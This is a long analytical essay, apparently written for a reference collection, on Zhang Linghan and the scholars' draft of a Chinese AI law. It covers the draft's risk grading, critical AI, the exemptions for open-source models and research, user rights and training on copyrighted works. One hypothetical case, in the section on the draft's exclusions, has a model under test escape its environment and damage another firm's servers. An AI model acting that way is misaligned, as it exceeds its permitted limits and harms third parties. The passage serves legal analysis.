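# Zhang Linghan and the scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law

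## Zhang Linghan and her case for a single AI law

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, where she works on the regulation of algorithms, data and AI. She is the first-named author of the Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars) (the "scholars' draft"), a 96-article proposal that she and six co-authors published on 16 March 2024. The draft has no official standing. China regulates AI through a growing number of separate rules and, as of early December 2026, has no single national AI law. Zhang argued for one in 2024. The government had announced such a law in 2023, but it dropped the name from its plans in 2025 and took up the idea again in 2026.

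In *Zhang Linghan* (2024), written for TIME's list of influential people in AI, Charlie Campbell reports that she serves on expert committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, and that she has taken part in consultations on many laws and regulations about algorithms, data protection and online platforms. She sits on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and by April 2026 she directed her university's Institute for AI Law and Governance. Campbell credits much of China's progress in regulating AI to her influence. He may be right, but he names no rule that she shaped. He also counts the scholars' draft as something China had done, although seven scholars wrote it and no state body has adopted it.

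### The rules China already had

Zhang recounts the earlier history in an opinion piece for China Daily, *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Chinese regulators began with recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks search results and fills a user's feed. Provisions in force since March 2022 require platforms to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo security assessments. Regulators issued provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning realistic artificial images, sound and video, later in 2022. These put most of the burden on the company that offers the service, which has to label synthetic content, correct misinformation and make sure its technology suppliers and users follow the rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in 2023. They deal mainly with the content of services and give developers more freedom at the model level. Zhang reads the word "interim" as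 a sign that the regulators expected a broader AI law later.

All three are ministry-level rules. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, complained that this low rank limits both what the rules can cover and the means they can use. His essay appeared in *人工智能法* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a symposium of separately signed essays that Beihang University's social-science journal printed in May 2024. The lawyer Zeng Lin gave an example to the Procuratorate Daily reporter Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*. China's Copyright Law has no clause on training AI models. The Interim Measures do forbid infringing intellectual property in training, but a court can use them only to reason about a company's duty of care and the standards of its industry, not to decide whether an infringement took place. Only a statute or an amendment to one can change copyright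 law, so more ministry rules would not close this gap.

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in its yearly legislative plan that it was preparing to submit a draft AI Law to the National People's Congress Standing Committee, the body that would review and pass it. The State Council uses "preparing to submit" for bills it does not yet plan to send that year. Still, the announcement prompted legal scholars to start writing.

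### The scholars' draft and the Model AI Law

Before China passes an important law, scholars usually offer two or three drafts of their own, according to Global Times, the state-run newspaper that covered the launch of the AI law draft in Beijing. These drafts give the officials who will write the actual bill detailed clauses to consider, though the officials don't have to follow them. Zhang told the paper she believed the AI law draft provided directions for future legislation.

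Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which lists six authors besides Zhang: Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. Cheng is a senior engineer, and the others hold academic posts.

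The scholars' draft is easily confused with the Model AI Law, a rival proposal from a group under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou Hui's group released its version 1.0 first, in August 2023. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Webster and Zhou record that Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, wrote at the time that it was the opening step in a "likely lengthy and complicated process". Version 2.0 came out in April 2024, a few weeks after the scholars' draft. The updated expert draft with whistleblower protection that was in the news in April 2025 was version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, released on 29 March, rather than a revision of Zhang's draft. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China explicitly identifies it as version 3.0.

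The two proposals differ in how they would supervise AI. Zhou's group wants a negative list. Anyone who develops or offers AI on the list would need a licence beforehand, services off the list would register once they passed a certain number of users, and everyone else would need to do neither. One national AI authority would run the system so that companies don't face overlapping regulators. Zhang and her co-authors would instead sort AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do ("grading and categorization"), with extra duties only for a class they call critical AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Model AI Law as centralized and precautionary and the scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. Two of them, Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu, share their names with contributors to *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, so this is probably not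 a rival's distortion. Still, "precautionary" fits the licensing of listed activities much better than the rest of Zhou's scheme, under which a company that only does research and development does not have to register.

### What kind of law she wanted

Zhang set out her own position in a 2024 article in the law journal 法律科学, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"). She starts from the premise that countries now compete over both AI technology and the rules for it, so a Chinese AI law has a foreign audience as well as a domestic one. The law also has to allow for a technology whose course nobody can predict and suit Chinese conditions, though it can borrow from China's earlier internet legislation and from foreign law. She concludes that it should aim to promote development, put people at the centre of its design, contain only general provisions, and adopt a form of supervision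 that fits the country's present stage and can be completed gradually. She gives much of the reasoning in her essay in the 2024 symposium.

On development, Zhang starts from China's position in the world's AI industry. She calls the United States the front-runner and China a "leading follower" (领先的追赶者), ahead of most countries but still behind the United States. Cheng Ying, her co-author, uses nearly the same phrase in the symposium and spells out the implication that supervising all AI alike would discourage innovation and could slow China's efforts to catch up. Zhang therefore wants the law to include a chapter on promoting AI, organised around computing power, algorithms and data. She also wants lighter duties for providers and some relief from liability.

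She backs this with a slogan, "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). Her footnote cites a June 2023 People's Daily report on a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business representatives, so the phrase comes from a politician rather than from an analysis of AI risk. It only partly supports her case. It is a fair reminder that falling behind has its own dangers, such as dependence on foreign suppliers, but it doesn't help a legislator with the ordinary decision of whether a particular safeguard is worth the growth it would sacrifice. Yang Jianjun, who is named second on the 96-article scholars' draft that they both signed, emphasizes safety instead. He argues in his symposium essay that safety is the precondition of AI's long-term development and that the law should uphold it as a value throughout.

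The draft's opening allows either reading. Article 1 lists innovation and a healthy industry first among the law's purposes, ahead of national security and individual rights. Article 3, the first of the principles, is about ethics and requires a "people-centered" approach. Zhang points to that placement as evidence of her second commitment. She writes that no innovation should come at the expense of individual rights, and for this reason the draft has a separate chapter on users' rights, including equality, privacy and the right to refuse. She also wants developers to build special functions for people disadvantaged by the digital divide. To reconcile these protections with lighter duties for companies, she would place the heavy obligations on critical AI and reduce them for other AI, so a great deal depends on where the law draws the line between the two.

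Her third commitment is to a law in the "general provisions" style (总则式). The term recalls the opening part of a civil code, which lays down principles for the more specific parts that follow. Zheng Zhifeng, another co-author, describes the approach in the symposium as stating, leaving blank and filling in. The law should state what experience has settled. Where there is no consensus, as with property in data, it should leave a blank and include a clause that later legislation can build on. He notes that even the Civil Code, which deals with far more settled matters, leaves many such blanks. Cheng adds that the clauses should be "coarse rather than fine", with separate statutes for fields like self-driving cars and medicine. The scholars' draft may not fully fit this description, since it runs to 96 articles and has special rules for nine kinds of use, from AI in the courts to social robots.

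Finally, Zhang wants the rules to be open to revision. The responsible department would reassess its grading standards in light of new technology, fields and uses, and would update its guidelines without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute. A warning system and graded emergency plans would deal with unforeseen risks. Zhou Hui objects in the same symposium that if the grading criteria are unclear, companies cannot tell what they will have to comply with, and their costs rise. He prefers his list for that reason. Neither side has much evidence. A list would also need updating as the technology changed, though a company could check whether its product was on it.

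### The case for narrow rules

The main alternative to both proposals is to keep making separate rules for each problem. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy as Zhou, defended this approach in an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He argues that AI in finance has little in common with AI in a hospital or a car, and that rules for a single field can be precise, whereas a comprehensive law ends up with empty principles. China already has practice in "small, fast and targeted" rule-making. Meanwhile, court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes are providing experience that a national law will need. Zhi does want such a law eventually, but he would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules are working.

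Zhi's worry about empty principles applies directly to Zhang's general-provisions format, since a law that leaves the details for later may have little effect until they are added. But narrow rules have drawbacks that he mostly passes over. Cheng reports that companies struggle to tell where the evaluation of a large model ends and the ethics review begins, and that some of the requirements overlap. The problem of rank also remains. Zhi himself would like algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment eventually moved from ministry rules to higher law, and so he concedes a good part of the argument for a statute.

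In *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported experts' warnings that the lack of a unified framework was hampering the legal system. Her leading example, however, suggests that courts can decide such cases without an AI law. A Hangzhou court ruled against a financial technology firm that had told a worker AI could replace him, then dismissed him for refusing a demotion and pay cut. The judges held that saving money was not a "material change in objective circumstances", which existing law required for firing him. Training data and copyright make a better example, because the statute does not address the issue.

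### From a named bill to "comprehensive legislation"

The State Council kept the AI Law in its 2024 legislative plan but dropped it from the 2025 plan, replacing it with a phrase about advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. The annex that sets out the year's bills, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 16 for submission to the Standing Committee and another 25 in preparation. Neither group includes an AI law, although the AI Law was among the bills in preparation two years earlier.

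Zhang disagreed with the many readers who saw this as a retreat. In essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily, summarised in the May 2025 issue of AI Safety in China, she argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that the new wording signalled a change of method, toward updating the whole legal system instead of rushing to pass one statute. She expected legislators to write AI into laws already under revision, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, while regulators kept issuing small, targeted rules. Comprehensive legislation would come last. The newsletter reached a similar but more reserved conclusion, that the AI Law was still under consideration but no longer urgent.

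Much of what she described has since happened. In October 2025 a spokesman for the Standing Committee's legislative office presented an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as a response to AI (China Daily, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, 2025), and the revised law contains AI clauses. Regulators issued rules on labelling synthetic content in 2025 and on human-like chatbots and companions in 2026. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, with provisions for self-driving cars, reached the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, according to the People's Daily reporter Zhang Cong in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). This last item is poor evidence of foresight, because the bill was already in the 2025 annex when Zhang Linghan named it.

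In 2026 officials also began discussing a comprehensive law again. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated by Sun (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, along with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. The Standing Committee's plan of the same day was more guarded. It asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and made review depend on circumstances. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, undertook to speed up the "AI Law" by name, as ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the commission, referred more broadly to "foundational, comprehensive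 legislation" on AI, which would provide the main framework for the country's AI rules. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

No official draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Standing Committee was in session the day Wang spoke, but the agenda in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026) covered subjects from water to cross-border corruption and included no AI bill. Meanwhile, on 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for judges in AI disputes, including some relief for open-source developers. In October Zhejiang University published its own expert draft, which responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

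The return of "comprehensive legislation" to the State Council's plan a year later gives some support to Zhang's view in 2025 that the new wording did not mean the government was giving up on a general law. But she had set no date, and a prediction that small rules will come now and a large law eventually is hard to refute. Officials may also have lost interest in 2025 and then changed their minds. "Comprehensive legislation" does not have to mean the single statute she helped to draft, although the planning agency's words in July suggest that at least some officials have a single statute in mind.

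Her own emphasis has also shifted. In the China Daily piece of April 2026, written for foreign readers, she praises the small and fast approach and suggests that good governance "may depend less on a unified grand design" than on the capacity to respond and adjust. She still calls this a transition toward a comprehensive framework, so she has not abandoned the goal. In 2024 she wanted a law of general provisions first, with later rules filling it in. Instead, the specific rules are arriving first and a general law will have to fit around them, as Zhi recommends.

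## How the draft sorts AI by risk

Zhang promised light duties for most companies and heavy ones for a few, so the scholars' draft has to distinguish between them. It sets basic duties for nearly everyone who develops or offers AI, then grades AI systems and adds further duties for the class it calls critical AI. Article 95 excludes several kinds of AI from the law, and the exclusions for free open-source AI and for scientific research are broad enough to cancel much of the grading's effect.

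### Basic duties and grades

Article 41 of the scholars' draft requires AI developers and providers to take organisational and technical measures against security incidents. They must regularly check their open-source frameworks, software, hardware and deployment environments for weaknesses, monitor for attacks in real time, and keep logs. Their countermeasures should be proportionate to the size and probability of the risk, and take into account the state of the technology and the cost.

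Article 42 adds a risk assessment before release. It covers possible bias, effects on the public interest and on individual rights, whether any legally required ethics review took place, and whether the protective measures are adequate. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It has to repeat the assessment after a significant change and keep the report for at least three years, but it does not have to send the report to anyone or wait for approval. Article 43 requires the company to act at once on any security incident and to report major ones promptly. The draft does not define "major" and leaves the reporting rules to departments of the State Council.

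Article 61 sets out a system for grading AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations. The oversight departments would write and revise the standards. Software that schedules freight for a whole province, for example, may be very important but not especially dangerous, and Article 61 has no rule for weighing one measure against the other. The draft also doesn't define a series of grades. The departments could create several, but the draft's extra duties apply only to critical AI.

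### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 lists three ways for AI to fall into the class. The first is use in critical information infrastructure, the Chinese legal term for networks and systems whose failure would do serious damage, such as those in power and finance. The second is a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity. The third covers foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, once their computing power, parameters and scale of use pass a certain level. Other statutes and State Council regulations could add to the list, but ministries could only write the standards that define "significant".

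The draft sets no numerical threshold for foundation models. It is also unclear whether a model must meet all three measures (compute, parameters and scale of use) or only one. A developer knows the first two when training ends but learns the scale of use only after release. In her essay for the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Zhang describes the same route as covering models of a certain capability level (能力级别), which is a different test, since a fairly small model can be very capable. There is a good reason to keep a number out of the statute, because a figure chosen in March 2024 would have become outdated. But a developer cannot tell from the text whether its model is critical, and Zhou Hui's complaint about unclear grading standards is stronger here than anywhere else in the draft.

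Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results. A provider that receives notice has 7 working days to register on a national supervision platform. The department then has 30 working days to complete the filing or ask for more material. This is a filing rather than a licence, and the article does not require the provider to suspend its service in the meantime.

Most of the other duties apply to both developers and providers. They must set up a dedicated security office, name a responsible person and publish that person's contact details. They must plan and build protective measures together with the system. Developers who label training data also need written labelling rules and a way to audit the work. At least once a year, developers and providers must assess the system's risks, correct what they find and report to the oversight department. They must tell users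 about risks and give them a practical way to supervise the system. They also need an emergency plan and may interrupt operation when necessary. A company that merges or dissolves must report this and deal with its critical AI as the department requires.

A company can do its own yearly assessment, so any independent check depends on the government. Article 62 provides for regular official assessments or third-party certification, random inspections, outside audits where necessary, and emergency drills. It is unclear how often inspections would take place.

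### General AI and the division of supervision

Article 77 applies to developers of general AI whether or not a department has classed their system as critical. They must ensure safety through "value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means getting a system to act in accordance with human values and intentions. Developers must also regularly assess the system's safety in light of its risks and capabilities, report the results, and make the system more transparent and explainable. The draft defines general AI as having broad cognitive capabilities usable in many fields, which plausibly covers the large chatbots already on sale, although the English translation of this article uses "AGI", a term that suggests a future machine with human-level abilities.

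The article sets no interval for the assessments, no test of whether alignment has worked, and no result that would stop a release. The drafters could hardly have written a test of alignment into a statute. According to Concordia AI's (2024) summary of a forum it held in Shanghai that July, a panel of researchers agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Still, a binding duty would have gone further than Chinese policy did then or for a good while afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk from frontier AI entered Chinese policy discussion through non-binding documents.

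Under Article 59 of the draft, each department of the State Council would supervise AI in its own field, and local departments would do the same down to county level. The draft would create no new regulator. Under Article 60, the departments would write rules for their fields, organise risk assessments, investigate violations and handle complaints. Article 58 adds a national coordination mechanism to work with them on shared standards, including those for grading and for critical AI.

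This works for a system with one obvious use, because health officials know more about hospitals than a general AI office would. But it works poorly for a foundation model, which may both tutor children and draft contracts. Cheng Ying, one of the co-authors, raises this problem in the symposium. She cites a British white paper's point that general-purpose models do not fit within any single regulator's remit, and asks that the law leave room for new coordinating bodies. Article 58 does so, but it does not specify which department would take charge of a foundation model.

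### Five cases

A company that sells a phone app for sorting holiday photographs has to secure the app, assess it before release and report any major incident. The assessment might well find a problem, since software that groups pictures by face can work worse for some people than for others, and Article 74 sets separate conditions for biometric data. But no department is likely to call the app critical, so the company probably won't have to register it or report every year. A customer sorting family pictures has no duties, because Article 95 excludes personal and family use.

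A hospital system that ranks patients by urgency is critical AI on almost any reading, because a wrong ranking can kill someone. The provider would have to register within 7 working days of the notice, name a responsible person and assess the system every year. It would also need an emergency plan that covers how staff will rank patients themselves if the system fails. Article 72 also limits AI in medicine to "a reference", so a clinician would have to make the decision. This may protect patients less than it seems to, because a nurse on a crowded ward may follow the ranking every time, and the draft provides no way to check whether the nurse considered each decision or followed the ranking out of habit.

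A more serious weakness in the hospital case is that the extra duties begin with the notice, and the draft sets no deadline for sending one. Until the notice arrives, patients depend on the provider's own Article 42 assessment, which nobody outside the company is required to have read. Article 49 preserves any licence that other laws require, so medical device rules might require a licence sooner, but the AI law itself would not.

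A company that trains a large foundation model and sells access to it falls under Article 77 as a developer of general AI, and it must complete the Article 42 assessment before launch. The model becomes critical once it passes a level that the draft doesn't state and a department declares it critical. If scale of use counts, this could happen months after launch, as the model gains customers.

The company might instead publish the same model free of charge with open weights, so that anyone can download the numerical parameters and run it. Article 95 says the law "shall not apply" to free and open-source AI. On a literal reading, registration, the yearly assessment, the alignment duty and even the assessment before release would no longer apply, although the model's capabilities would be unchanged. There is no exception for large models. The company that made the model would have no duties,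 though a business that built a paid service on the weights would be a provider with duties of its own.

The literal reading may be wrong. The draft defines neither "free" nor "open-source", and many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. A company might also give the weights away and charge for a hosted version, which the law would presumably still cover. Article 90 contains a special liability rule for open-source foundation models, which would be pointless if every such model were already exempt. Perhaps the drafters meant it for open-source models that are not free.

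In the last case, a company that has released nothing is testing a model, which escapes its test environment and damages another firm's servers. Article 95 excludes "AI scientific research activities", which the draft also does not define. Han Xuzhi, the co-author who explains the exclusions in the symposium, bases this one on purpose. The law would cover development aimed at supplying a product or service, but not research that produces neither.

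On Han's reading, a company preparing a commercial model would still need adequate security under Article 41 and would have to report a major incident under Article 43. It would not yet have to do the Article 42 assessment, which is required before a product goes to users, not before a test. The model would not necessarily count as critical, since it has no users. A university laboratory that had the same accident would have no obligations under the AI law, though ordinary civil and criminal law would still apply. Han's distinction is hard to apply at the time of an accident because it depends partly on how the work is eventually used. A company that had not decided whether to sell the model could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was doing research.

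### The case for the exclusions, and against

Han argues for excluding research because the law would otherwise require large numbers of university laboratories to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, which would slow science down. On open source, he argues that someone who gives a model away cannot really control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an ecosystem the industry depends on. Zhang supports both exclusions because they leave room for innovation. Openness can also help safety. According to Concordia AI, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued at the Shanghai forum that transparency leads to better datasets and lets other scientists check the work.

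The exclusions also follow existing Chinese practice. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that regulators revised the first draft of the 2023 Interim Measures to make clear that they do not cover research and development or services closed to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Zhu and co-authors, writing in Science, count open-source exemptions among the features of a Chinese framework that they consider friendly to innovation and openness. They too want a consolidated AI law, for clarity. Some of them work at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have both published open-weight models, so they are not neutral on open-source exemptions.

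Han's argument about control supports a much narrower exemption than the one in Article 95. It justifies excusing the publisher of a free model from monitoring its users or shutting the model down in an emergency, but not from assessing the model before release, which the publisher can do. If anything, that assessment matters more than it would for a hosted service, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

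The exemption could also cover some of the most capable systems in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, which it describes as a partly state-owned national champion, intends to keep publishing its weights. Under Article 95, such a developer could avoid the duties on foundation models by releasing its model for free, while a rival with a weaker paid product would have to register. The drafters could have kept the exemption for small projects and hobbyists but ended it at the level where a foundation model counts as critical.

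Zhou Hui's group is more careful here. In the same symposium, he says that version 2.0 of the Model AI Law would reduce or remove liability for providers of free open-source AI only under certain conditions. The EU AI Act also limits its broad exemptions for open-source software. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes, for instance, that open models remain subject to duties on third parties that supply high-risk systems.

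### Four levels, a list of permits, or a later notice

The EU Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, which Zhang Xuan, Wang Yuwei and Xu Qianyi of the law firm Guantao summarise in *观韬解读*. The Act bans AI whose risk is unacceptable and adds no restrictions at the lowest level. High-risk and limited-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, transparency and record-keeping. Cheng told Global Times that the EU's high-risk level covers eight areas of application, whereas the scholars' draft regulates only critical AI and keeps that class narrow.

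Cheng's contrast is too favourable to her own draft. Articles 41 to 43 impose duties on the maker of the photo app, who might face no additional duties under the EU scheme. The Chinese proposal is therefore stricter than the EU scheme on the lowest-risk AI but more lenient on the highest-risk AI, because it bans no class of AI outright. This seems inconsistent with the views of Yang Jianjun, the second-named drafter. In his symposium essay, he calls for a ban on certain kinds of evaluation of people from their biometric data, and for the law to prevent social scoring and the detection of emotions at work and in education. The draft he signed permits social credit scoring, subject to conditions in Article 76.

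The Model AI Law differs mainly in when the government steps in. Version 1.0, which Stanford University's DigiChina project published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), requires a permit before anyone develops or provides AI on the negative list. The national AI authority does a preliminary review within 10 working days and decides within 45 days, with a possible extension of 10. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must apply again if technical improvements or new uses change the risk, which could happen often if the developer keeps updating a model.

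A negative list could deal with two of the cases that the scholars' draft handles poorly. If the hospital system were on the list, officials would examine it before it was used on patients. A listed foundation model would need a permit before development began, so the developer could not avoid scrutiny just because it had not released the model. Wang and colleagues regard the scholars' approach, which imposes duties only after designation, as less of a burden on innovation. They are probably right about most software, because a provider can correct mistakes such as a badly sorted photo album later. The argument is much weaker where the first failure may be fatal or where the developer cannot withdraw the product.

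But until the list is written, it is no clearer than the grades. Jason Zhou pointed out in his contribution to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* that version 1.0 does not specify how the authority would develop the list. It does give two criteria, potential harm and importance to economic and social development, which are almost the same as those in Article 61 of the scholars' draft. Officials would therefore have to make much the same judgement under either draft.

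### "Value-based" or risk-based?

A few months after the draft came out, Zhang seemed to distance herself from risk as a basis for regulation. Concordia AI reports that at the July 2024 forum she pointed out limitations of a risk-based approach and said China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. She described this as separating immediate risks from uncertain future effects and considering short-term and long-term needs, including safe development, services and infrastructure.

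The scholars' draft is not "value-based" if that term means an alternative to sorting AI by possible harm. Article 61 sorts AI by possible harm, and Article 41 ties safeguards to the size and probability of the risk, which is plainly risk-based regulation. The importance criterion in Article 61 seems closer to Zhang's description, but it also involves a judgement about risk, since importance to the economy is a ground for closer supervision, presumably because the failure of an important system would do more damage.

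She may have meant, more loosely, that a law should begin with what a country wants from AI and treat harm as one consideration among several. This fits the draft's chapter on promoting the industry, but gives little guidance on how to grade a system. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, objects more definitely to regulation by risk. It argues that a law built only around a list of risks may fail to reflect what the technology can do at each stage, and that legislators should match a system's abilities to its tasks. The scholars' draft partly meets this objection, because its route for foundation models is based on size and use rather than a list of harms.

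By April 2026 Zhang was praising China's rules for responding to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This approach still regulates by risk but favors risks that have already appeared, which fits the distinction she drew in Shanghai between immediate risks and uncertain effects. It is harder to reconcile with Article 77, which would require developers to align and test general AI before anyone had seen how it fails.

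## Rights, copyright and liability in the draft

Under the scholars' draft, a company would have to register critical AI with the government and submit reports on it. Zhang and colleagues also set out what ordinary people could demand from the company, what the state would do for the company, and who would pay if its AI hurt someone. They are generous to developers on copyright and fines but stricter on compensation.

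### What people could demand

Article 33 requires a provider to give users its contact details, explain what the product is for and roughly how it works, and disclose its limits, its risks and any licence or filing. The provider must also tell users what rights they have and how to enforce them. Article 34 generally forbids companies from using AI to evaluate someone's habits, finances, health or credit without consent, or from collecting personal information they don't need.

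Under Article 35, a user may refuse AI or stop using it, unless it is part of the product's basic functions. Anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have the provider make the decision again with human participation. That person does not have to be a user, so these rights can cover loan applicants, who rarely operate the software that scores them.

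The word "solely" weakens this right considerably. If a bank clerk approves every score without reading it, the bank can argue that a human took part. The hospital system that ranks patients by urgency has the same problem. A patient could ask why it ranked him low, but Article 72 reserves the decision for a clinician, so formally there is no decision made solely by AI for him to reject. His request also goes to the AI provider, and if that is a software vendor, it can explain the ranking but cannot send a doctor to reassess him.

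A provider that refuses a request must give reasons within a "reasonable period", and the person who made the request can then sue under Article 40. Few people would sue over one unexplained refusal, so Article 92 lets prosecutors and consumer organisations sue when a provider breaks the law and infringes the rights of many people.

Article 37 would require employers to tell workers, when they sign their contracts, what AI the employer uses and what it does. Employers could not punish or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of AI, or use it to extend working hours illegally. This would give some protection to a warehouse worker whom software marks as slow. It would not have helped the Hangzhou worker whose employer told him AI could replace him, because managers made that decision. The duty to inform applies when workers sign their contracts, so it does not clearly cover systems the employer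 installs later.

Article 38 protects minors, older people, women, people with disabilities and others with weaker digital access or skills. Companies must consider their needs, help older people use AI safely, and build special functions to protect minors, including from addiction. The article has no exception for products that children never use, so on a literal reading a two-person company selling tax software would need functions to protect minors. Article 39 also requires help and training where a product involves someone's significant rights.

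### Computing power and data for industry

Articles 15 to 21 set out what the state would do for the industry. It would plan and build computing infrastructure, run public platforms that give small and medium-sized companies access to computing power, and support open-source projects. Provincial governments would open up public data and pool it for AI. The oversight departments would have industry bodies draw up a catalogue of recommended models. Much of this is worded as "the State encourages" or "the State supports", with no budget, price or deadline, so a start-up that could not get computing time would have little basis for a lawsuit. Article 16 does contain one definite power, which lets a provincial department replace the operator of a computing centre if that operator can no longer run it.

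In the 2024 symposium, Cheng Ying, a co-author, explains the emphasis on data. She reports that Chinese developers train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Domestic datasets draw mainly on local government portals and major news sites, and copyright makes it hard to add commercial data or the contents of CNKI, a large academic database. Cheng also asks for simpler filing for small companies. The draft gives these companies access to computing power and data but does not lighten their duties.

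### Training on copyrighted works

Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the works' original purpose or function, does not affect their normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owners' legitimate interests. Developers would also have to mark the source conspicuously. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission and allows laws or administrative regulations to add others, so an AI law could add this one.

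The draft would change the current legal position considerably. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, warn companies not to assume that training is exempt. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, think a court could well find that unlicensed training infringes the reproduction right, because the developer loads, analyses and stores the works on its servers.

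Georgetown's introduction to the translation describes the draft as allowing the use of copyrighted material for training "in most cases". This assumes that most training meets the three conditions, which rights holders dispute. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports that Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told a symposium in July 2026 that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use. He was speaking about existing law, but Article 24 takes its second and third conditions almost word for word from the Copyright Law, so his objection also applies to the draft.

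The first condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose one company trains a model on news photographs to spot storm-damaged roofs, and another trains on the same photographs to sell cheap news illustrations. The first use plainly has a new purpose. The second company could argue that its training does too, because the model extracts statistical patterns and nobody looks at the pictures. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡*, reject arguments based on how the technology works rather than what the finished model is for. They would have courts consider the model's final use, the developer's measures against infringing output, and the type and quality of the works. Article 24 allows for this approach, since a court could find that the illustrations harm the photographers' market, but the company would learn whether its use qualified only after it had trained the model.

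Cheng replies to rights holders that other countries already allow training on copyrighted material. She says American case law tends to treat it as fair use and Japan does not let copyright restrict it. The American position was less settled than she suggested. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material, although the tool was not generative AI. The EU's general exception for text and data mining lets owners reserve their rights, but the draft's Article 24 has no such opt-out.

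Her evidence of a data shortage is more persuasive, but Article 24 would only partly relieve that shortage. The article would remove the copyright claim, but it would not require CNKI or anyone else to hand over files. A developer who scraped them instead could still be sued for unfair competition, which Ye and his colleagues treat as a separate risk where the scraping substantially replaces the original platform's service.

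A possible compromise is statutory licensing, which lets a developer use a work without permission but makes the developer pay. Zhou Hui, who leads the rival Model AI Law, proposes both this and fair use in the symposium. Statutory licensing would answer much of the rights holders' complaint, though someone would have to set the rate and divide the money among a very large number of authors. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports that by April 2025 an updated academic proposal, presumably version 3.0 of Zhou's, recommended clarifying fair use for training open-source foundation models in particular. Not all authors' representatives oppose AI training itself. In MLex's *Chinese copyright group urges balance in China's copyright-regulation overhaul* (2024), Zhang Hongbo of the China Written Works Copyright Society supports AI development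 but wants the revised copyright regulations to guarantee protection for rights holders.

Article 24 gives authors only one thing in return, a requirement to mark sources. Cheng's essay describes this requirement as respect for the author's right to have their name on the work. Naming a website would satisfy the draft's wording but might not satisfy hers, and neither text explains how a developer should credit millions of authors.

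### Owning and labelling the output

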